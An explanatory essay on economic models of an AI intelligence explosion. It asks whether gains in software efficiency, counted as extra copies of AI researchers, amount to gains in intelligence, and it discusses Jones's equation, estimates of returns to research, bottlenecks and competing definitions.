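# Intelligence versus number of copies in models of the intelligence explosion

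## What do "smarter" and "more numerous" mean for AI researchers?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress keeps accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the term to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines. A few computer scientists wrote equations for the process over the following decades. Economists have recently begun studying it seriously, as AI companies hand more and more of their research to AI.

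Most of the equations measure research effort by adding up researchers. The standard research equation in economics uses a single total and doesn't distinguish between kinds of researcher, so someone twice as productive as a colleague counts as two colleagues. This implies that enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the equation is right, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and most people who have worked in a research group would probably agree.

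The same arithmetic applies to software. If researchers' output simply adds up, enough copies of a weak AI model can do as much research as a strong one, and copies are much easier to get than students.

### The loop, and why a model can be copied

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on a software intelligence explosion, in which progress comes from better algorithms alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which enlarges the effective research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

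Part of this loop is already happening. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and between March and August 2026 the part of the company's research and development that AI did while people supervised only at a high level grew from 1% to 26%. The loop may not end in an explosion, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, experiments need chips and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more, however good the staff.

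The loop could move quickly because a lab can add AI workers cheaply. Each human expert takes decades to raise and educate. A trained model is a file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can load it onto more chips to run another instance with the same abilities, without more training. Here, a "copy" means one such running instance.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips used for training can then run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that they could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier system of that time, each producing about ten words a second, and expected many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues reach a similar estimate by a different method. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of research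 tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, with a range of 2 million to 200 million.

These figures can't be read as numbers of scientists, because they depend on how much an expert-level system costs to run and which tasks are counted. Chan and colleagues assume that such a system will cost about as much to run as today's systems. Forethought considers the case where it costs far more. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. The token method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which counted digital workers only on tasks that AI could already solve.

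### More copies, faster copies, smarter copies

An AI workforce can grow because a lab runs more copies, because each copy runs faster, or because the copies are smarter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for minds far beyond the human level. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the terms:

- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It is especially good at jobs that split into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation.
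- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster.
- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

The guide has a homely comparison for this. A better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

More copies and faster copies both give a lab more thinking per day, but speed helps more when the work is hard to divide. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one would. The ten also have to spend time communicating. The guide therefore argues that a fast system can do whatever a comparable crowd can, at least as well. It raises one possible exception, which is that human groups bring together people with different knowledge and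 approaches. Copies of a single model mostly lack that advantage because they all know the same things.

As the guide points out, it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of an intellect by a particular factor. Doubling the number of copies or their speed has a clear meaning, but "twice as smart" needs a definition, and people can reasonably disagree about which one to use.

Bostrom gave a reason to think the distinction matters less in the long run. The three kinds of superintelligence differ in what they do well directly, but each could eventually build the others, so all three can indirectly do the same tasks. This is especially relevant to AI research, which aims to build better minds. But the argument assumes systems that already far outperform people. Weak models would first need enough ability to do the research, and nothing in the argument suggests that large numbers alone would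 provide it.

In practice, AI researchers would probably become more numerous, faster and smarter at the same time. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for a millionfold gain in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Such a gain might yield 1,000 times more copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which implies that the remaining factor of 250 went into making the copies smarter. Modelling the whole gain as extra copies would instead give a million times the workforce at the old level of ability.

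### What the computing power is for

"Compute", the field's word for computing power, has three uses. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run it. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, for instance by training small models to see whether a new method works.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and development and inference for its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the training runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute budget in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. The rest of each budget went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other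 research. These are shares of spending, and the shares of actual computation could differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do.

When a lab uses AI for its own research, the AI's thinking uses inference compute and the experiments it orders use experimental compute. Extra copies therefore supply more thinking but no extra experiments. Tadepalli states that "compute" in the model means only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and sets aside whether a shortage of training or experimental compute could stop an explosion.

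A lab can use the same efficiency gain to run more copies of a model or to build a smarter one. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 1,000 copies of its model, and a researcher finds a method that halves the computing needed per parameter (the parameters are the numbers adjusted in training), both in training and in running. The lab can now run 2,000 copies of the old model, or it can train a model with twice as many parameters on the same data. With the new method, training the bigger model takes as much computing as training the old one did. Running each copy also takes as much as before, so the lab can run 1,000 copies of the better model.

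AI companies both improve their models and make them cheaper. Forethought describes the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly making the same thing cheaper, and the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as making something better. Developers were generally much more excited by the better models and tended to adopt the most powerful one available, which is some evidence that counting copies alone misses much of the value.

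The number of copies doubles if the lab keeps the old model and stays the same if it trains the better one. To fit both outcomes into a single measure of AI progress, a modeller has to decide how many old copies a new copy is worth. If the modeller chooses two, the lab's options come out equal, but only because of that choice. Chan and colleagues admit that it is "currently unclear" how the measure should trade one kind of gain against the other.

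### Bottlenecks and elasticities

A bottleneck is the part of a process that limits the whole, so that improving the other parts does little good.

Suppose the lab with 1,000 copies has a research project made up of 100 tasks that must be done one after another, each of which takes the human staff an hour. The AI can do 60 of the tasks, at ten an hour. The project then takes 6 hours of AI work and 40 hours of human work, or 46 in all. Doubling the copies cuts the AI's part to 3 hours, if that work divides perfectly, and the total falls to 43. Even if unlimited copies cut the AI's part to zero, the project would still take 40 hours, because the 40 tasks that only humans can do are the bottleneck.

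Now suppose the lab instead trains the better model, which can do 70 of the tasks at the same pace. The project takes 7 hours of AI work and 30 of human work, for a total of 37 hours. No number of copies of the old model could finish that quickly. But this result depends on the invented figure of 70. If the better model could do only 62 tasks, the project would take 44.2 hours, and the lab would have done better to double its copies. We would need evidence to know how many more tasks a model can do after a given improvement.

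An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one percent. If research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the number of researchers, 1% more researchers produce about 0.5% more output. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by about 1.4, and doubling output takes four times as many researchers. With an elasticity of 1, output would be proportional to the number of researchers.

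A related measure, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily one of two inputs can replace the other. At zero, neither input can replace the other, as in the project above, where all 100 tasks have to be done. Below 1, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck. At infinity, enough of one input can always replace the other at a fixed rate, which is what a formula assumes when it adds weak researchers to strong ones.

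How much extra copies can raise research output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. In that model, if AI can do 60% of the tasks, output is limited to about ten times what the humans would manage alone, however many copies are added. With an elasticity of zero, the limit is only 2.5 times, the same as cutting the 100-hour project to 40 hours.

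### GPT-2, a weak model

GPT-2 is a convenient weak model for the puzzle because its abilities are well known and it clearly can't do research. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. Radford, the star researcher in Tadepalli's example, is the first name on the post. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

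The model was impressive for its time. It wrote coherent paragraphs, sometimes for a page or more, and could do a little translation, summarising and question answering without training for any of them. It scored 70.7% on a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, which was a record at the time, though people score 92% or more. But it also repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI found that it took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on highly technical material.

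Forethought describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could write working code, while GPT-2 "largely just babbles". The difference came mostly from more training compute, which went into a better model instead of more copies of the old one.

GPT-2 also had a short context, meaning it could take into account only 1,024 tokens of text at a time. That is about 750 English words, so a single copy could not process even a short research paper all at once.

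## Why do most models of an intelligence explosion count researchers?

Most models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. It gives the speed at which technology improves:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ is each researcher's productivity, which is the same for everyone.

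The duplication exponent λ reflects how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because people repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating. The difficulty exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

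growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology lowers the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve by about 29%. If λ is 0.6, keeping growth steady then requires 1.78 times as many researchers each time technology doubles.

Ord explains that in Jones's account, better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the growing population kept technology advancing. The theory is popular among economists. Forethought notes that it can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially, which is hard to explain with many rival theories.

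### Replacing people with copies

A lab with automated researchers gets twice as many of them from each doubling of efficiency, whereas nothing in Jones's economy guarantees 1.78 times as many researchers whenever technology doubles.

To put this into the equation, modellers let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and write the research workforce as

L = C·A

where C is the computing power that the lab devotes to running its researchers. This assumes that AI does all the research. Substituting C·A for L gives

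dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). In a software intelligence explosion C is fixed, so only the last factor changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down. The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. After efficiency doubles, the lab needs 1.78 times as many researchers to keep up its growth rate. It gets twice as many, so each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last (2 raised to the power β − λ). If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8. The lab then needs 2.38 times as many researchers but still gets only twice as many, so each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last.

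Such small differences add up over repeated doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If β is 0.5, the tenth takes a little over three months, and the whole thousandfold gain takes under four years. If β is 0.75, the tenth takes 15 months, and the same gain takes more than eight years.

In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into about seven and a half years, and A becomes infinite at the end of that period. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The modellers expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail, much as exponential growth describes a young population well until it runs out of room.

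The infinity also depends on raising A to a power. Ord shows that if dA/dt = A log(A) instead, A would eventually grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. Infinite growth in finite time also requires the duration of each feedback loop to shrink towards zero, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that last months.

Replacing L with C·A predates the recent economics work. According to Ord, the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (in 1985) and Hans Moravec (in 1999 and 2003) made the same substitution in equations about AI speeding up the improvement of computer chips.

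The letter r has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, while most of the other works discussed here use it for λ/β. Both exceed 1 in the same cases, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their sizes aren't comparable. In the examples above, λ/β is 1.2 and 0.8, and Ord's r is 1.1 and 0.85. Since λ is at most 1 and β is above zero, Ord's r stays below 2 in this model, while λ/β has no upper limit. From here on, r means λ/β.

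### The loop with papers instead of exponents

Forethought's 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a version of the model that needs no calculus. A fixed stock of hardware at first runs one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. All researchers are equally productive, and none ever improves. The papers' only effect is to reduce the computing power that each researcher needs.

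Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, the second takes six, and the third takes 18. The lone researcher needs two months for the first doubling. The hardware can then run two researchers, who need three months to write the next six papers. Four researchers then need four and a half months for the next 18. Progress keeps slowing because the work triples with each doubling of efficiency, while the workforce only doubles.

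Now suppose each doubling of the researchers' efficiency takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first doubling still takes two months, but two researchers can write the next three papers in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the tenth takes under five days, and the model reaches infinite efficiency eight months after the start.

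Forethought then replaces the invented paper counts with r, which it defines as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. An r below 1 rules out an explosion in this model, but with an r of 0.7 software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

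These figures ignore duplication, so they set λ to 1. Including it moves every path closer to steady exponential growth. If r is 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last without duplication, and 0.93 times as long when λ is 0.6. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up also depends on λ.

### Where intelligence drops out

In L = C·A, efficiency changes only the size of the workforce. If A rises a thousandfold, a lab that ran 1,000 automated researchers can run a million, all with the same abilities. Raising δ, the productivity of each researcher, could represent better researchers, but δ is a constant. This is why Ord calls the result a "labour explosion".

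The paper-writing model explicitly leaves out smarter researchers, as Eth and Davidson point out. Outside that model, they define r more broadly, counting an improvement in quality as a doubling of software if it raises AI's output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition includes smarter researchers, but only by converting their extra intelligence into an equivalent number of copies.

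L must also be a number of researchers, but the equation doesn't test whether the things counted can do research. Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by starting their model once AI can perform every task in AI software research. Before that point, C·A is only a number of running programs. If someone replaced L with a million times as many copies of GPT-2, with λ at 0.6, the equation would show research going about 4,000 times as fast (1,000,000^0.6 ≈ 4,000). Increasing L also always speeds up progress immediately, however large L already is, even though real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

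### Why modellers accept this

An equation about intelligence would be easy to write. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Basil Halperin and two other economists, describes one in words, from a simple 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In that model, a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on how much capability it already has. With increasing returns, capability becomes infinite in finite time, and with decreasing returns, its growth decays towards zero. The mathematics is nearly the same as in the efficiency model.

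Intelligence is hard to quantify in a model because it has no agreed unit, and the value of r depends on the unit chosen. Suppose one modeller measures AI on a scale A and finds that r is 0.8, while another uses a scale B equal to A squared. Each doubling of A is two doublings of B, so r is 1.6 on scale B. The change of scale moves r from below 1 to above 1, even though the AI systems and the research are the same.

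To know which r has to exceed 1, modellers need to know how much research a doubling on the scale produces. Nobody knows this for intelligence. For efficiency, the answer follows from the definition, because doubling the efficiency of running a model doubles the number of copies. The rating in my chess example below would also be a poor choice of A without a known link of this kind.

The chess example comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate equations like Jones's. Stockfish, a free chess program, improved greatly between 2013 and 2024. Players normally measure such progress in Elo points, a rating based on game results, but the survey measures how much less computing newer versions need to play as well as older ones. *Estimating Idea Production* notes that it is often unclear whether A should be a given measure of progress, its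 logarithm or its exponential.

Another advantage of efficiency is that people have measured it. OpenAI found that the computing needed to run image-recognition systems at a given standard fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Forethought cites both results and contrasts them with ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting GPT-3.5 for conversation and giving it a convenient interface. Users clearly found ChatGPT more helpful, but it is hard to measure that improvement in doublings.

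Researchers are an easy input to count, at least roughly. Databases list who wrote each paper, and governments publish figures on jobs, degrees and research spending.

Finally, economists had already applied versions of Jones's equation to computing hardware, agriculture, medicine and whole economies. Forethought adds evidence from manufacturing, where the cost of an item often falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. The evidence is indirect because it concerns production more than research, and Forethought lists the equation among the places where a mistake could overturn its analysis. It still considers the equation much more plausible than the main alternatives.

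I find these reasons good ones for starting with efficiency.

 They are weaker reasons for stopping there, because Forethought itself thinks that new capabilities have mattered more than cheaper versions of old ones.

### How the models differ

The main works in this line use Jones's equation for different purposes. Davidson's 2023 work estimated returns to research by dividing one growth rate by another, a shortcut described below. Erdil and colleagues focused on the statistics of estimating r in any field. Eth and Davidson used estimates of r to ask whether fully automating AI research would set off a software intelligence explosion.

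Davidson and Tom Houlden's report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, puts probability distributions on the model's three key parameters and runs it many times with random draws. They assume efficiency can rise by between 6 and 16 further factors of ten, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, before it hits effective limits. Their framework can also include both human and AI researchers, with the AI share growing over time.

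Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, widen the model to the whole economy. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, so better chips help software and better software helps chip design. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

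AI still enters this larger model as a stock of workers. In their column, the economists calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have been unusually high in hardware. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

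The 13% figure relies on a formula in which tasks that only humans can do never become a hard bottleneck. The economists think such bottlenecks are important, but say that sufficiently fast automation of new tasks could offset them. An explosion could still take many decades if the loops are only just strong enough to pass the threshold.

The case for a software-only explosion is weaker than the case for one that includes chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% probability that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips.

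### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 28% a year and the number of researchers by 7%, r is about 4. This works when both have been growing exponentially for some time. Erdil and colleagues also developed methods that allow for random jumps in progress, such as the jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network.

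Forethought collected the central estimates from Erdil and colleagues for five areas of software, and added a rough calculation for algorithms in general and Davidson's earlier figures for hardware.

| Area | Estimate of r | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Computing needed to train systems, 2012–2022, against the number of authors of relevant papers |
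| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Amount of data needed in training |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Efficiency of chess programs |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | Efficiency of programs that solve these problems |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic problem) | 3.5 | Efficiency of programs that solve these problems |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Median efficiency gain of 28% a year on very large problems, against growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees |
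| Computing hardware | About 7, or about 5 for graphics chips in 2006–2022 | Computing power per dollar against cumulative research spending |

Most of the central estimates are above 1. But only image recognition and reinforcement learning are close to modern AI, and the range for image recognition includes values below 1. For language models, Forethought could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that r was at least as high as for image recognition.

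Forethought then adjusts for things that the measurements miss. Better ways of using a trained model might raise r by up to a factor of two, and improvements in capability might raise it by a similar amount, so Forethought's best guess is 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress may have come from the extra experiments this allowed. For a lab with fixed hardware, Forethought lowers the range to roughly 0.5 to 2. Without duplication, an r of 0.5 makes each doubling take twice as long as the last, and an r of 2 makes it take 0.71 times as long, so the range doesn't settle whether progress would slow down or speed up.

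### Why the data are weak

Efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence, but it still has to be inferred. An algorithm may save a lot of computing on large problems and little on small ones, or help with one test and not with another. Erdil and colleagues describe two ways to get a single number. Researchers can pick a test and a passing score and track how much computing it takes to reach that score, or they can fit a model that averages over many results. Neither is satisfactory, and published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, according to Tadepalli.

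Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured progress might be due to better training data rather than better algorithms, and that a handful of innovations might account for much of the gain in efficiency. Those innovations help more at larger scales of training compute, so part of the apparent progress in software could come from using more chips. A lab with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on repeating that part. Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting those makes an explosion look more likely.

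In L = C·A, A is the efficiency of running copies, but most of the data are on the efficiency of training. For image recognition the two improved at similar rates, with doubling times of 15 months for running and 16 for training, but the rates can differ. If a new method allows a model half the size to do the same job, each copy needs half the computing, while training needs only a quarter, because smaller models also need less training data. If all progress were of this kind, training efficiency would have to rise fourfold to double the number of copies, and an r estimated from training efficiency would have to exceed 2, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. Forethought expects other methods, which reduce only the computing needed to run a model, to roughly offset this.

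Research effort is also hard to measure. For a chess program, one could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group usually grows much faster, which makes r look lower. Ideas also come from neighbouring fields whose researchers aren't counted. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their 2020 study of research productivity, but gave up because they couldn't assemble a data series covering all the relevant research, from electric generators to LEDs.

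The choice of how to measure research effort affects the estimate of r, even in the rough calculation for algorithms in general. US programming jobs grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, while bachelor's degrees in computer science grew about 25-fold. Using jobs gives an r of about 4.8, and using degrees gives about 3.7.

The data often can't show which measure of research effort is best. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure improves the equation's fit significantly over setting λ to zero, which would mean that effort has no effect on progress. That is absurd as a theory of research, so the result shows how little the data can establish. The equation has three unknown parameters, and estimating them requires at least four observations of A, or more if progress is noisy. For many areas of AI, researchers have only an average growth rate. Estimates of r also vary substantially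 with the assumptions made about the noise.

Counting researchers also ignores differences in ability, just as the models do. Suppose a field's efficiency doubles every 9 months and its number of authors doubles every 12 months, so r appears to be 1.33. If the field is growing by taking in less able people, real research effort might double only every 18 months, and r would be 2. If newcomers are more able than existing researchers, r would be lower than it appears. Correcting for this would require measuring how much more a better researcher contributes, which the modellers had hoped to avoid.

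## Is rapid growth in the number of AI researchers an intelligence explosion?

Rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is not an intelligence explosion in the original sense of the term. I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, to describe what would follow from a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. As Ord points out, Good was assuming that this step could repeat, with each machine building one more intelligent than itself. A lab that goes from a thousand automated researchers to a million with the same abilities has not built a more intelligent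 machine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of self-improving AI, also made intelligence the central quantity. In a 2007 post for MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing up three ideas under the name "the Singularity". The first was that technological change feeds on itself and so keeps accelerating. The second was that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. The third, the intelligence explosion, was about minds that are smarter than the smartest humans and can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction.

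By this classification, growth in the number of equally able researchers looks more like accelerating change than an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He observed that several people had written formulas for sharp speed-ups in technology or the economy, but hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. In his announcement, he asked for work on the explosion "qua cognitive intelligence" instead of on technological acceleration. Most of the models that followed were about efficiency.

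The writer Vernor Vinge called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it we would get only "a glut of technical riches" (*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*).

### Later definitions

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from Good onwards, which differ on what has to grow explosively. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2010 about AI that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett described a "software-only singularity" in which AI researchers improve their own algorithms, which lets a lab run even more virtual researchers. Their description mentions only an increase in the amount of AI, not the much smarter AI that Chalmers's version requires.

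The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, A. They assume that an AI that can perfectly replace human AI researchers already exists. With a fixed stock of chips, C, the number of copies, L = C·A, grows exactly as fast as A. Rapid growth in the number of copies therefore counts as an intelligence explosion under this definition, even if no copy gets smarter.

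*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion more strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which AI keeps its own capabilities accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Growth in the number of copies meets neither definition by itself, because the paper's model treats capability and efficiency as different variables, and efficiency could accelerate while capability stayed below some ceiling.

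They also reject Good's "unquestionably", since diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent an explosion even if a machine can design a better one.

Other definitions concern only speed. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill described an intelligence explosion as several years of AI progress compressed into one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats any exact threshold as fairly arbitrary and doesn't choose one. If only speed matters, it makes no difference whether the progress comes from more researchers or better ones.

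### Ord's "labour explosion"

In the standard model, the lab uses every gain in efficiency to run more automated researchers. Ord argues that this is a model of an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap.

Ord still finds the standard model useful as "something of a lower bound", because the automated researchers could also work on making AI smarter at any point, and the best plan presumably combines this with efficiency work. Suppose efficiency work alone would give a lab a million automated researchers in four years. If the lab can also train smarter ones, it can still follow the original plan, and has reason to change it only if it expects to do better.

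This argument works if the starting AI can already do all the research, as it can in models that start from full automation. If the AI can do only most of the research, the lab can't follow the efficiency-only plan without people, and the model's prediction for that plan is wrong.

Tadepalli's model gives a sense of the size of the error. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, then unlimited copies can multiply the research effort of the human staff by at most

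(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, the limit is about 10 times for an AI that can do 60% of the tasks, 370 times at 90%, and 130,000 times at 99%. If a lab's AI can do 90% of the tasks and the lab runs copies equivalent to 1,000 times its human staff, Tadepalli's formula gives about 200 times the research effort. The standard model, which counts copies, would overestimate this lab's research effort at about 1,000 times.

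The standard model can be a lower bound only if its estimate of r leaves out improvements in capability. Forethought's best guess of 1 to 4 includes an upward adjustment for these improvements, so a forecast that uses it already contains some of the gains that Ord would add.

### From more copies to smarter ones

Whitfill and Wu connect the number of AI researchers to their intelligence in a footnote. Effective training compute is the lab's training compute multiplied by A. If the intelligence of AI rises without bound as effective training compute rises, explosive growth in A also means explosive growth in intelligence.

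The footnote doesn't specify how quickly intelligence rises with effective compute. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that in recent years each 1,000-fold increase in effective compute has raised capability by one "GPT", roughly the gap between one numbered GPT model and the next. If that pattern continued forever, intelligence measured in these steps would have no upper limit, so the condition in the footnote would hold. But a millionfold improvement in algorithms would raise intelligence by only two steps, even though it would let a lab run a million times as many copies of its old model.

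Growth can therefore look much less explosive on a scale of intelligence than on a scale of efficiency. In Ord's example, a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on. If A grew like this, the first GPT-sized step would take about 12 months, and the next three would take about 5, 4 and 3 months. The steps keep getting shorter, but their total number grows only with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth. If A instead became infinite in finite time, the number of steps would become infinite on the same date.

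The footnote also assumes that the same algorithmic improvements help with both training and running models. A method that only reduces the compute needed to run a finished model allows more copies without making any of them smarter. To benefit from better training methods, the lab also has to train new models, which takes time and may require data it doesn't have.

It may be wrong to multiply training compute by A in the first place. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that progress in algorithms has helped mainly at large scales of training. They give an extreme version of this in which capability is

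C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Suppose T is fixed at 100. As A rises from 1 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Any further improvement in A does nothing until the lab gets more chips. In this case A could explode, and the number of copies with it, while the intelligence of the best model stayed exactly where it was.

Cunningham and colleagues don't claim the extreme case is true. They suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large-scale training because labs kept buying more chips. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for and find different methods.

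Ord doubts more generally whether unlimited effective compute would be enough. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Performance might level off on tasks that lack a clear way to rate the output, however much compute a lab has. An AI could then still be worse than people at some kinds of thinking at the end of an explosion in efficiency.

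### Why intelligence is hard to measure

Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. Most tests of AI measure capability, usually as the share of a set of tasks that a system completes. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is instead the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. Ord describes this as capability per unit of input, such as data or computing power.

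If Chollet is right, some gains in efficiency are gains in intelligence, and the gap between a labour explosion and an intelligence explosion is smaller than Ord's terms suggest. For example, a system that learned chess from a tenth as many games would be more intelligent. But running GPT-2 on a tenth of the chips, which is the kind of gain that produces more copies, presumably wouldn't make GPT-2 more intelligent, since the model would learn nothing new.

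Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to choose a numerical scale. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings in chess. Elo is a logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ignoring draws, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means odds of 100 to 1. If a chess program gains 400 points every decade, its progress can correctly be described as linear in Elo or as exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

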